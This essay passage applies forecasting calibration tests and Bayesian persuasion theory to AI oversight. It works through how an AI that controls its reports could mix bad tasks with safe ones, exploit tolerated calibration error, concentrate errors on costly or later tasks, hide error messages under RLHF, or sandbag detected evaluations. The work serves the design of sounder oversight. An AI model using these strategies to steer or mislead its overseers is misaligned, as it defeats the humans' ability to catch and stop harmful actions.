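Forecasters can escape this construction by choosing their forecasts partly at random. In 1998, Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can do so in a way that is almost certain to be calibrated in the long run, whatever the weather does. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof:

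1. Treat forecasting as a game against an opponent called Nature, who picks the outcomes. The forecaster's loss is the reliability term of the Brier score.
2. Suppose Nature had to reveal its strategy in advance, though not its random choices. The forecaster could then work out the probability of each outcome, round it to the nearest multiple of some small fraction, and be calibrated up to the rounding.
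3. By the minimax theorem, a classic result about games in which one player's loss is the other's gain, it makes no difference who commits first if both may randomize. So there is a random strategy that does just as well without knowing Nature's.

The forecaster has to see past outcomes but doesn't need to know what caused them. Each day's outcome must be chosen before that day's random forecast is revealed. An AI that reads the overseer's credence before acting breaks this condition, and it could again misbehave exactly when the credence is low.

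An ignorant forecaster could still pass if an auditor checked calibration separately on even-numbered days, after every rainy day, and on any countable list of such selections. In 2003, Alvaro Sandroni proved a much more general result about tests that give a verdict after a fixed number of forecasts and outcomes. If a forecaster who knows the true probabilities has at least a 95% chance of passing such a test, whatever those probabilities are, then someone who knows only the test can also have at least a 95% chance of passing, on every possible sequence of outcomes.

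The proof again uses the minimax theorem. If Nature announced its strategy, the forecaster could report the true probabilities, which the test has to pass. Foster and Vohra point out that keeping the test secret doesn't help the tester, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of possible tests, which is itself a test of the same kind.

### Which tests escape?

Each way around Sandroni's theorem gives up one of its assumptions. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests*, found that some tests resist manipulation by ignorant forecasters, but these tests must use predictions contingent on data not yet observed. Such a test examines the forecaster's whole rule, including what the forecaster would have predicted if events had gone differently. Human overseers can't write down all of these predictions, but a designer can run a monitoring model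 on histories that never happened.

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test of this type that starts with a fixed list of outcome sequences. It rejects a forecasting rule if the actual outcomes match sequences on the list for so long that the rule gave such a match an extremely low probability. A forecaster with the true probabilities passes with probability 1, while every random strategy for choosing a rule fails on some sequences. But Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that an ignorant forecaster is likely to fail, and Foster and Vohra note that for related tests the wait before a failure can be extremely long. This makes the result hard to use in practice.

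Other tests assume limits on what the forecaster can compute or what the world can be like. Fortnow and Vohra designed a test in which the outcomes encode a large number followed by its factors. To pass without knowing the true probabilities, a forecaster would have to factor large numbers, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Al-Najjar and colleagues assume that a forecaster can learn the true process, and require the forecaster to name a date by which they will have learned enough to make sharp long-term predictions. Both tests can catch ignorant forecasters, but an auditor needs some reason to think that the assumptions fit the AI system being audited.

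Comparing several forecasters is more promising for oversight. Feinberg and Stewart's *cross-calibration* test groups tasks by the combination of forecasts they received and checks whether each forecaster is calibrated within every group. Suppose one overseer reads the honest monitor's reports and another always says 10%. Two thirds of the tasks where the first says 2/3 warrant intervention, so the second overseer's 10% is badly wrong there, and the second fails while the first passes. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019) notes that an expert who knows the true process is guaranteed to pass this test, no matter what the others do. But Foster and Vohra report that if none of the forecasters knows the truth, they can all pass a comparative test with false forecasts.

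A designer can also choose a test that may fail someone who knows the true probabilities. Suppose a specification rejects every overseer whose Brier score is above 0.05. If the tasks were completely unpredictable, it would reject even an overseer who correctly said 10% each time. That would be unfair as a test of expertise, but the designer loses little, because an overseer who can't tell dangerous tasks from safe ones isn't much use. The honest monitor passes easily with a score of 0.040, while an overseer with no information about individual tasks can't expect to score below 0.09 if each task has an independent 10% chance of warranting intervention. The score still describes only past tasks. If an AI reports honestly during the audit and selectively afterwards, its overseer would be poorly informed about later tasks despite an excellent record.

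## How far can an AI steer a perfectly calibrated overseer?

If an overseer is calibrated, 5% of the tasks to which they give a 5% credence in warrant turn out to be bad. Calibration doesn't determine how many tasks get that credence, or which ones, and an AI that controls the reports can choose both. An overseer can therefore be perfectly calibrated and still approve far more bad tasks than they would have with honest reports.

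### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers it equally bad to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty, so she convicts when her credence in guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants every defendant convicted. He can't lie about the evidence, but he decides which witnesses to call and which tests to run, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

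Without any investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, on average:

| Result | Guilty | Innocent | Judge's credence in guilt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating | 30 | 30 | 50% | Convict |
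| Exonerating | 0 | 40 | 0% | Acquit |

The judge convicts 60% of defendants even though she knows that only 30% are guilty. She still reasons correctly, and her credences are perfectly calibrated. They average 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, the same as the base rate.

Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that rational updating constrains only this average. For any set of credences that averages to the base rate, some investigation produces it. The prosecutor can exploit this because the judge convicts once her credence in guilt reaches 50%. A credence of 90% is no more use to him than one of 50%, so he mixes innocent defendants in with the guilty until she is only just willing to convict. If the sentence instead rose in proportion to her credence, the average sentence would be the same under every investigation, and he would gain nothing.

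The judge gets no benefit from the evidence. Her verdicts are right for 70 of the 100 defendants, the same number as if she acquitted everyone without a trial.

### The same method under a permission requirement

An AI is in the prosecutor's position if it knows which tasks are bad, controls the report and wants the overseer to approve as many bad tasks as possible. Let π be the base rate of warrant and x the share of bad tasks that the AI reports as clean. It also reports every safe task as clean, because safe tasks dilute the bad ones. After a clean report, the overseer's credence in warrant is

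πx / (πx + 1 − π)

The permission requirement lets the AI proceed only if this is at most ε. Multiplying out gives πx(1−ε) ≤ ε(1−π), so

x ≤ ε(1−π) / (π(1−ε))

Using more kinds of report would not help the AI. For any report that leads to approval, at most a fraction ε of the tasks with that report can be bad, so there are at most ε/(1−ε) bad tasks for each safe one. Adding up the tasks across all such reports gives the same limit, because the number of safe tasks is fixed.

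In the running example, π is 0.10 and ε is 0.05, so x can be as high as 47%. Each bad task needs nineteen safe ones as cover, and 900 safe tasks can cover about 47 of the 100 bad ones. Per 1,000 tasks, this AI compares with the honest monitor as follows:

| | Honest monitor | AI that mixes bad tasks with safe ones |
|---|---|---|
| Bad tasks approved | 10 | 47 |
| Safe tasks stopped | 45 | 0 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 67% | 100% |
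| Credence in warrant after a clean report | 1.2% | 5% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.040 | 0.045 |
| Value to the human | 665 | 0 |

The reports are worth nothing to the human, even though an auditor would be reassured that the AI raises no false alarms, its overseer is perfectly calibrated, and the Brier score is below the 0.05 cut-off considered earlier. At a credence of exactly 5%, approving a task is no better than stopping it, so the bad tasks cancel the entire value of the 900 safe ones.

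Kamenica and Gentzkow also give a graphical method that works for other payoffs. They plot the AI's payoff against the overseer's credence that a task is safe, then draw the lowest concave curve on or above the graph. The height of this curve at the base rate is the most the AI can get. If the AI earns 1 for each approval, its payoff is 0 at credences below 95% and 1 at credences of 95% or more. The curve then rises in a straight line from 0 at a credence of 0% to 1 at 95%. At the base rate of 90%, its height is 0.9/0.95, or about 94.7%, which is the share of all tasks that the overseer approves.

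The AI can pass a larger share of the bad tasks when they are rarer. With a tolerance of 5%:

| Base rate of warrant | Bad tasks per 1,000 | Bad tasks the AI can pass | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 42 | 21% |
| 10% | 100 | 47 | 47% |
| 6% | 60 | 49 | 82% |
| 5% | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 2% | 20 | 20 | 100% |

When π is at or below ε, every bad task can pass under the requirement, even without any reports, as in the earlier example with no monitor. A 5% tolerance therefore gives no protection against an AI that needs stopping on at most one task in twenty.

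A designer could lower the tolerance, but limiting the AI to ten bad tasks would require a tolerance of 10/910, or about 1.10%. Even a clean report from the honest monitor leaves a credence in warrant of about 1.16%, so an overseer who relied on that monitor would have to stop every task.

These figures assume that the AI commits to a reporting policy and that the overseer knows it, as the judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow call commitment a strong assumption, but they prove that a sender who can't commit never gains more from communication than one who can. So 47% is the most an AI can get approved if its overseer reasons correctly about its policy. An overseer who is wrong about the policy may approve more, as when the AI hid every flag.

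### A calibration test doesn't prevent this

An overseer may not know the AI's policy but can compare the AI's past reports with outcomes. Jain and Perchet (2026), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, work out how much this protects the overseer. In their model, an expert issues a probability forecast in each period, a decision maker acts on it, and both then see the outcome. The decision maker starts with no beliefs about the world or the expert's strategy. If the expert's calibration error so far is within a set margin, the decision maker treats the next forecast as correct and chooses the best action for it. Otherwise, the expert incurs a penalty for that period.

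In one example from the paper, each day's weather is the same as the previous day's with probability 80%. An honest forecaster announces an 80% chance of rain after a wet day and 20% after a dry one. A strategic forecaster can pass the same calibration test while announcing only 60% and 40%. When the true chance is 80%, this forecaster announces 60% two thirds of the time and 40% otherwise. When the true chance is 20%, the proportions are reversed. It then rains on 2/3 × 80% + 1/3 × 20% = 60% of the days with a 60% forecast. A forecaster who announces 100% and 0% fails, because some of these forecasts turn out wrong.

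Jain and Perchet prove that this pattern is general. A calibrated expert's forecasts must be a *mean-preserving contraction* of the honest ones, which means the expert can merge honest forecasts into weighted averages but can't make them more extreme overall. Conversely, an expert can merge them into any finite set of such averages and still be calibrated. In another of their examples, users of a financial platform spend more time on it when its forecasts are vague. If the true chances are 5% and 95%, the platform may do best to announce 15% and 85%.

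The main theorem follows from this result. In the long run, an expert who knows the true probabilities can earn exactly as much under the calibration test as by persuading a decision maker who knows their strategy. The test thus takes the place of the prosecutor's commitment. This decision maker has only the expert's track record to go on, whereas the judge had to know how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

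The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The process that generates the outcomes is stationary and ergodic, which roughly means that its statistics don't drift and that one long record is enough to reveal them. The honest forecasts take only finitely many values.
- The permitted calibration error shrinks to zero, but slowly enough that a calibrated expert who follows a fixed rule rarely fails the test.
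- The penalty for each period of failure is greater than (1+√2)L. To find L, list the expert's payoffs from an action in each possible state, take the square root of the sum of their squares, and use the largest result over all actions.

The penalty must be large because an expert might otherwise fail on purpose occasionally so that the remaining periods contain more favorable outcomes. Jain and Perchet show that the gain from this is at most proportional to how often the expert fails, so a large enough penalty outweighs it.

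For an AI that earns 1 from every approval and 0 from every stopped task, L is √2, so the penalty must exceed 2+√2, or about 3.4 approvals per period. Stopping all its tasks until its record recovers would leave it with 0 each period, which is too mild a penalty for the theorem to apply. With a low penalty, the AI might do even better by sending uncalibrated reports.

Merging also works for an AI that knows no more about the tasks than the honest monitor. If the AI turns a random 40% of the monitor's flags into clean reports, the credence in warrant after a clean report rises from 1.2% to 5%, and 46 of the 100 bad tasks go ahead, almost as many as if the AI knew exactly which tasks were bad.

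An AI that knows only the base rate can also stay calibrated, but it gains less. Jain and Perchet show that if the outcomes follow a stable Markov chain, an expert who doesn't know the chain can guarantee doing roughly as well as if they always announced the long-run average. In the running example, the AI would report 10% for every task, and the overseer would stop them all. The AI can steer a calibrated overseer only because it knows more about individual tasks than the overseer does.

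Overseers who learn from experience instead of testing forecasts may be worse off. Jain and Perchet consider a decision maker who treats forecasts as labels and mostly chooses whichever action has worked best after the same label in the past. In their example, the expert uses one label when the chance of an event is 20% and another when it is 80%, then swaps the labels halfway through. Because the decision maker takes time to adjust, the expert's average payoff is about 2.5 per period, compared with 2 under the calibration test.

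### Training an AI on what people can see

The prosecutor plans his investigation, but an AI can learn to control what people see without anyone designing it to. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of attempts at a task, and training makes the AI more likely to produce the kind they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that when evaluators see only part of each attempt, training rewards the AI for how good an attempt looks to someone with the evaluators' beliefs, which may differ from how good it is.

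In the paper's main example, an AI installs software and can hide error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the evaluator can't tell whether the AI skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error. If the evaluator thinks hiding is unlikely enough, training teaches the AI to hide errors. In a small experiment, the AI learned to hide errors in exactly the cases the theory predicted.

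Lang and colleagues define two kinds of failure by comparing the trained policy with a truly optimal one:

- *Deceptive inflation*: evaluators overestimate the AI's performance by more on average, and the AI looks better to them.
- *Overjustification*: evaluators underestimate the AI's performance by less on average, but its true performance is worse. For example, the AI may produce a long log that nobody wants to read, just to show that an installation worked.

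They prove that if the system's state fully determines what evaluators see, a policy that is optimal for training but not in reality must show at least one of these failures compared with any truly optimal policy that training would not favor.

These evaluators are not calibrated about the AI's actual behavior. Lang and colleagues note that the problem disappears if the evaluator knows the AI's exact policy and reasons perfectly, although they consider this unrealistic. Calibration helps here but not in the courtroom because the two senders' payoffs depend on beliefs in different ways. Training rewards the AI according to the evaluator's estimate of its performance, and a calibrated evaluator's estimates average out to the truth whatever the evaluator sees. The prosecutor's payoff depends on a verdict that changes when the judge's belief crosses a threshold. So even if perfectly calibrated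 evaluators trained an AI, an approval threshold would still reward it for choosing what its overseer sees.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) treats an AI's claims to have followed instructions as Bayesian persuasion, and argues that RLHF rewards text that makes users believe the AI complied. If the reward were proportional to that belief and users were calibrated, the AI's claims could not raise its average reward. They could do so only if users were miscalibrated or the reward were a nonlinear function of their belief.

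*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes taking evaluators' beliefs into account during training. It describes an earlier experiment in which evaluators watching a video thought a simulated robot hand was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the training process represents this belief, it can treat their praise as approval of grasping and not of what the hand did. But even knowing evaluators' beliefs exactly may not reveal what they want. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the AI was suppressing errors, so feedback can't show how much people mind the suppression.

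### Withholding information for the overseer's benefit

An AI may also hide something to help the overseer. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study an assistant with exactly the same goals as the human. In their terms, an action interferes with the human's observations if it gives the human less information than another action with the same effect on the world. They show that a human who knows the assistant's policy can still form calibrated beliefs, though with more uncertainty, so they don't call the interference deception.

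In one example, a user asks for a list of a program's versions. Only some are compatible with the user's other software, and only the assistant knows which. The assistant can't send messages, but it can remove versions from the list. Its best policy is to hide all the incompatible ones. Each removal on its own takes away information, but a user who knows the policy can infer that every remaining version is compatible, so the policy as a whole provides information. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of user and assistant policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere. If the assistant can send messages freely, it doesn't need individual actions that interfere either.

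These results assume that the human responds optimally. In another example, a user who sometimes makes mistakes chooses between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual reveals which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary reveals only which is better. The user makes more mistakes when the settings seem closer in value. In Emmons and colleagues' model of human error, with its rationality parameter set to 1, the user earns about 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The average is lower with the manual because the user often chooses wrongly after learning that the better setting is worth only 1.

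### An honest report or no report?

Withholding information is therefore not enough to make an AI manipulative. Manipulation works against the overseer's interest, so we need to compare the outcome with what would have happened otherwise.

A calibrated overseer can be compared with one who gets no report from the AI, as in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026). In the paper's model, a human guesses a string of bits, and an AI that knows the string wants the human to guess 1 as often as possible. Yachbes and Tardos prove that when the AI uses the reporting policy that is best for itself, the human gains at most half the difference between the accuracy achievable from base rates alone and perfect accuracy. The human gains nothing if the bits are independent but may gain something if they are correlated. In one six-bit example with correlated bits, accuracy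 rises by about 26%.

But this baseline can never show that an AI has harmed an overseer who knows its policy and responds optimally, because the overseer could always ignore the reports. Carey and Everitt's guarantee, which compares the human's outcome with the outcome of shutting the AI down, has a similar weakness.

Comparing the outcome with an honest report works better. In the table, the honest report is the monitor's unaltered output in the first two rows and the full manual in the third. The first two rows give values per 1,000 tasks, and the third gives the value of one choice:

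| What the AI does | Its own reports | No reports | Honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes 47% of bad tasks (base rate 10%) | 0 | 0 | 665 |
| Hides every flag (base rate 4%) | 200 | 200 | 836 |
| Shows the summary instead of the manual | 3.93 | 2 | 3.86 |

The first two policies leave the human much worse off than honest reports would, so they count as manipulation if the AI chose them to win approval. Both satisfy the permission requirement, even though the second lets through every bad task. The summary is not manipulation, because it helps the user more than the manual does. The outcome for the human matters here, not the amount of information, since an AI that overjustifies gives people more information but leaves them worse off.

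What counts as an honest report is less clear, because an AI can't pass on everything it knows. If the AI in the first row told the overseer exactly which tasks were bad, the human would earn 900 instead of the 665 they earn with the monitor. Designers therefore have to specify which report to use for comparison. The monitor's unaltered output is a reasonable choice, since they can record it and work out what the overseer would have done given that output.

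This comparison doesn't rule out dishonesty that benefits the human. Emmons and colleagues describe an assistant that makes a choice between two similar computers look like a choice between two different kinds. The user's answer reveals which kind they prefer, so the assistant can choose better for them later. If the user ends up better off, this is not manipulation by the standard above, but the user could still reasonably object to being misled.

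## How much more manipulation fits inside a tolerated error rate?

An AI could get 47% of bad tasks past a perfectly calibrated overseer. But perfect calibration is not a workable requirement, because every audit covers a limited number of cases. In an audit of 1,000 tasks from the running example, an overseer with exactly the right credences would typically show a calibration error of about 0.7 percentage points by chance. So a requirement that honest overseers can meet has to allow some error, which an AI can exploit.

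### What one percentage point of error allows

Yiding Feng and Wei Tang study this problem in *Persuasive Calibration*. In their model, a designer builds a predictor that observes the kind of case and announces a probability for some outcome. The designer knows the true probability for each kind of case. A decision maker knows nothing about the environment or the predictor, so they treat the announced probability as correct and choose the best action for it. The designer may prefer different actions, and can use any predictor whose calibration error is within a fixed budget δ.

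In the running example, the AI is the designer, and the overseer approves a task if the announced probability of warrant is at most ε. Suppose again that the AI can tell which tasks are bad and tries to get as many of them approved as possible. Its best strategy is to announce exactly ε for every safe task and for the bad tasks it chooses to get approved, and 100% for the other bad tasks.

Let b be the share of all tasks that are bad and approved, and s the share that are safe and approved. Among approved tasks, the true frequency of warrant is b/(b+s). The gap between this and ε, weighted by the share of tasks it applies to, is

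(b+s) · (b/(b+s) − ε) = b − ε(b+s)

The forecasts of 100% are correct and add no error, so the budget requires b − ε(b+s) ≤ δ. As before, the AI uses every safe task as cover, so s = 1−π. Rearranging gives

b ≤ (δ + ε(1−π)) / (1−ε)

with b never above π, since the AI can't pass more bad tasks than there are. Announcing several different numbers below ε wouldn't help, because a lower number only widens the gap.

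With π = 0.10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.055/0.95, or about 5.8% of all tasks. The AI can therefore pass 58% of the bad tasks, up from 47% with no calibration error.

| Permitted calibration error | Bad tasks approved per 1,000 | Share of approved tasks that are bad | Value to the human per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 | 5.0% | 0 |
| 0.5 points | 53 | 5.5% | −100 |
| 1 point | 58 | 6.0% | −200 |
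| 2 points | 68 | 7.1% | −400 |
| 5 points | 100 | 10.0% | −1,000 |

The AI's reports gave the human no benefit when there was no calibration error, and any error makes them harmful, because an overseer who ignored them and stopped every task would at least break even. In this example, each point of error reduces the human's payoff by 200 units per 1,000 tasks. However, Feng and Tang construct a case in which a somewhat larger error budget leaves the decision maker better off.

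An error allowance large enough for ordinary human judgment gives almost no protection here. The earlier overseer who went by hunches had a calibration error of 4.7 points, which caused no losses. If a specification allowed that much error, an AI could pass 97 of the 100 bad tasks.

The designer also cannot make up for a loose budget by lowering the tolerance. With ε at 0.1% and δ still at one point, the AI can get about 11 of the 100 bad tasks approved. About 1.2% of approved tasks are then bad, twelve times the tolerance. As ε approaches zero, the share of all tasks that are both bad and approved approaches δ.

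The budget matters most when bad tasks are rare. Every bad task can pass once the calibration error δ reaches π−ε, which is five percentage points in the running example. If only 1% of tasks were bad and the tolerance were 0.1%, a calibration error of 0.9 percentage points would be enough for all of them to pass.

### Why forecasts become too extreme

An AI that wants approval needs only to make tasks look safer than they are. Other goals can give it a reason to exaggerate in both directions. Feng and Tang consider designers whose payoff depends only on what the decision maker does. They prove that there is always an optimal predictor whose low forecasts are too low, whose high forecasts are too high, and whose forecasts in between are exact. Either exaggerated range may be empty.

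Suppose a monitoring model earns a point for every incident settled without human investigation. The human overseer dismisses an incident if their credence that a shutdown is warranted is 5% or less, shuts the system down if it is 95% or more, and otherwise investigates. Out of 1,000 incidents, the true probability that a shutdown is warranted is 10% for 300, 50% for 400 and 90% for 300. If the model reported these probabilities honestly, the overseer would have to investigate all 1,000.

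With an error budget of three percentage points, the model can announce 5% instead of 10%, and 95% instead of 90%. This shifts 60% of the forecasts by five points each, which uses the whole budget and settles 600 incidents. The model leaves the 50% forecasts unchanged, because moving one to 5% or 95% would use nine times as much of the budget for the same gain.

The general result holds because, as before, merging forecasts adds no calibration error. If a middle forecast gave the designer a higher payoff than a weighted average of a lower and a higher one, the designer could gain by merging some cases from both sides into the middle forecast. An optimal predictor has no such gains left, so the designer's payoffs, plotted against the forecasts the predictor uses, lie on a convex curve. A convex curve that falls and then rises is steepest at its two ends, where shifting a forecast by one point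 gains the most. The designer therefore uses the tolerated error to make extreme forecasts more extreme. If the curve only rises or only falls, as it does for an AI that simply wants approval, the designer exaggerates forecasts at one end.

Feng and Tang point out that neural networks often show this pattern of exaggerated extremes after ordinary training, and suggest that their theorem explains it. So an auditor who finds the pattern can't treat it as evidence of manipulation.

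Feng and Tang give a polynomial-time algorithm for computing an optimal predictor of this kind under the calibration error used here, so finding a good one doesn't require unusual computing power. The algorithm works even if the designer's payoff depends on the case and the outcome as well as the action. For related error measures, they give an efficient method that comes as close to the optimum as desired.

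Their designer has to know the true probabilities, but *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) shows that past examples can be enough. It requires only that forecasts be right on average among the cases that lead to the same action. If an overseer either approves or stops tasks, the average forecast among approved tasks must match the fraction that were warranted, and the same applies to stopped tasks. The paper's algorithm learns a predictor that is nearly the best for the designer within a chosen class and exceeds the error budget by only a small margin. The number of examples it needs doesn't depend on how many different situations can arise. So a developer who trained a model for approvals, subject to a calibration check, could end up with a predictor like this without working out a strategy for misleading anyone.

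### Penalties for miscalibration

A specification could penalize every unit of miscalibration instead of allowing a fixed amount. *Costly miscalibration* (Guo and Shmaya, 2021) studies a platform that recommends products and is penalized for miscalibration, for example through damage to its reputation. One of its cases is the property site Redfin, which defined a "hot home" as one with at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. Of the 2,150 hot homes that Guo and Shmaya tracked in Cook County, Illinois, only 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time.

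Their customer can't see the platform's algorithm. Unlike Feng and Tang's decision maker, who takes forecasts at face value, the customer considers what the platform would gain by exaggerating and discounts its forecasts accordingly. If miscalibration carries no penalty and the customer wouldn't buy without further information, the platform would recommend everything, so its recommendations would have no effect.

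In an *equilibrium*, neither the platform nor the customer can do better by changing only its own strategy. Guo and Shmaya look for the equilibrium that is best for the platform, and prove that for several common measures of miscalibration, the platform can reach it with calibrated forecasts. When the penalty is low, the customer buys only some of the recommended products, so the platform gains less by recommending too many. As the penalty rises, the customer can trust recommendations more, and the platform's payoff increases. With a high enough penalty, the platform earns as much as if it could publicly commit to an algorithm, as the prosecutor commits to an investigation.

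We can apply this to the running example by supposing that the AI gets a reward of 1 for each approval and a penalty of λ for each unit of calibration error. If it adds one more bad task to the group it announces at 5%, the error on that task is 0.95, so it gains nothing as long as the overseer approves tasks in that group with probability at most 0.95λ. Once λ reaches about 1.05, the overseer can approve all of them, and the AI again passes 47% of the bad tasks. At half that penalty, the overseer can approve about half of the group.

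In both cases, the credence is still exactly 5%, so the AI's reports don't benefit the human. The penalty makes the reports believable, but only the AI benefits from that.

An overseer who reasons this way is still better off than one who trusts every number. They would realize that an AI with a one-point budget might announce 5% when the true frequency is 6%, and refuse. The losses in the table above arise because the overseer takes the AI's forecasts at face value.

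Conversely, a forecast can be miscalibrated without deceiving anyone. In one of Guo and Shmaya's examples, the platform announces that a product is certain to be good when the true chance is 50%. The customer knows the true chance and buys anyway, because 50% is enough for them. An audit would find a large calibration error even though the customer's beliefs are accurate.

### The same error rate can do very different amounts of harm

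As the earlier example of code and email reports showed, errors can all fall on one kind of task without changing the average. Statisticians have studied this problem closely in *conformal prediction*, which turns a predictor's single guess into a range. The method measures how far off the predictor was on held-out cases, then makes the ranges just wide enough to cover about 95% of those errors, so that they contain the true value 95% of the time. This works for any predictor, provided that new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones.

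*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) calls this guarantee *marginal coverage* because it holds on average over everyone. A doctor whose predictions have 95% marginal coverage could be wrong about every patient under 25, as long as the predictions for older patients are accurate enough to compensate. *Conditional coverage* would require 95% accuracy for patients with any given characteristics. When those characteristics vary continuously, a method that makes no assumptions about the data can guarantee this only if the ranges it predicts are infinitely wide on average.

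Barber and colleagues also consider a compromise in which coverage must be at least 95% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. An overall error rate of 0.5% would achieve this, because even if every error fell on one such group, its error rate would be at most 0.5%/10% = 5%. This approach requires very wide ranges, but they prove that no method free of assumptions can do much better.

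The same arithmetic applies to oversight. If 5% of approved tasks are bad, the error rate could reach 10% in a category that makes up half of the approved tasks, 50% in one that makes up a tenth, and 100% in one that makes up a twentieth. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) points out that, for a language model, the average is taken over prompts. A low overall error rate therefore guarantees little about an unusual kind of request.

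Errors can fall mostly on the worst cases without anyone intending it. Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, audited forecasts of Alzheimer's disease markers. Overall coverage was at the promised level, but standard methods fell short for high-risk groups in 57 of the 68 combinations tested. When the promised coverage was 90%, ranges fitted to the whole population covered only about 83% of visits by patients with severe symptoms. Groups defined by age, sex, education or race showed no shortfall on average, but coverage was about five points too low for people aged 80 or over and up to nine points too low for people with less education.

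Calibrating separately for each group is one remedy, but small groups may have too little data. Zhong and colleagues explain that with n held-out cases, a finite range can't guarantee coverage above n/(n+1). A group therefore needs at least 19 cases for 95% coverage and 99 cases for 99%. In one of their datasets, separate calibration covered only 58% of visits by patients with two copies of a high-risk gene, against a target of 95%. They improved on this by using the available data more efficiently and never letting a group's range be narrower than the whole population's.

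An AI may also be able to choose when errors occur. The AI that passes 58 of the 100 bad tasks with a calibration error of about one point could spread those 58 approvals evenly over the deployment. It could instead stop every bad task among the first 420 tasks and pass every bad one among the remaining 580, with the same overall error. An audit of the early tasks would then find no bad approvals, but 10% of the later approvals would be bad.

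An AI could do even more damage by choosing the costliest tasks. So far, every bad task has cost 19 units. Suppose instead that 90 of the 100 bad tasks cost 10 units each and the other 10 cost 100 each, so that the average is still 19. The honest monitor misses ten bad tasks, and the expected loss depends on which ones:

Misses spread evenly: 9 × 10 + 1 × 100 = 190

Misses all among the costliest tasks: 10 × 100 = 1,000

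The 855 safe tasks with clean reports are worth 855 units, so the human gains 665 units in the first case and loses 145 in the second. The error rate, calibration error and Brier score are the same in both. Expected loss is the probability of a miss multiplied by the average loss per miss, and an error rate limits only the probability.

### How much testing can rule out a rare failure?

A designer worried about serious failures can test for them directly. Suppose an AI goes through n independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate were p, the probability of this would be (1−p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. We can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes how doctors use this *rule of three* to estimate the risk of complications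 that haven't yet occurred, since a run of successful operations doesn't show that the risk is zero.

The number of trials needed grows with the stakes. In the table below, the last column gives the cost of a failure at which the AI's failures would cancel the value of its safe tasks, each of which is worth 1:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Break-even cost of one failure |
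|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 19 |
| 1% | 299 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 999 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 9,999 |

If one failure does about 10,000 times as much harm as a safe task does good, the designer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure just to show that the AI does more good than harm. A single failure in those trials would raise the upper limit on the failure rate by more than half.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the security firm APIsec, considers a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts. A run with no harmful outputs is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, but it barely distinguishes 0.1% from 0.05%, because the result is 77% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one.

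More revealing trials can reduce the number needed. Kaur gives the example of an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe models and 10% of the time against acceptable ones. One failed attack is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary prompts without a model failure, when comparing failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. But if the attack succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, the tester learns nothing from its failure about which kind they have. It is hard to measure how well an attack separates the two kinds when the model failures it is meant to reveal are too rare to observe.

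The rule of three also requires independent trials. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines selected results published by AI developers and warns against using their counts as n. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, and one Anthropic result counted tasks on which the model had up to 30 attempts. Suppose a tester runs 60 randomly chosen tasks 50 times each and sees no failures in 3,000 runs. If the AI always fails on certain tasks and never on others, the tester has only 60 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate is then about 5%, compared with 0.1% for 3,000 independent trials.

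When testing does reveal failures, developers can fix the ones they see, but other kinds may remain. Testers can use the number of kinds seen exactly once to gauge how many they have missed. If 1,000 tests turn up 12 kinds of failure once each, a standard estimate puts the chance that the next test reveals a new kind at 12/1,000, or 1.2%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) develops upper limits on this chance that remain valid however long the tester decides to continue.

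All of these limits assume that the AI behaves the same way in use as in testing. That assumption can fail because the tasks differ. Conformal guarantees also may not hold when the data change, as *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) notes. The assumption can also fail because the AI recognizes the test, and Kaur points out that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect.

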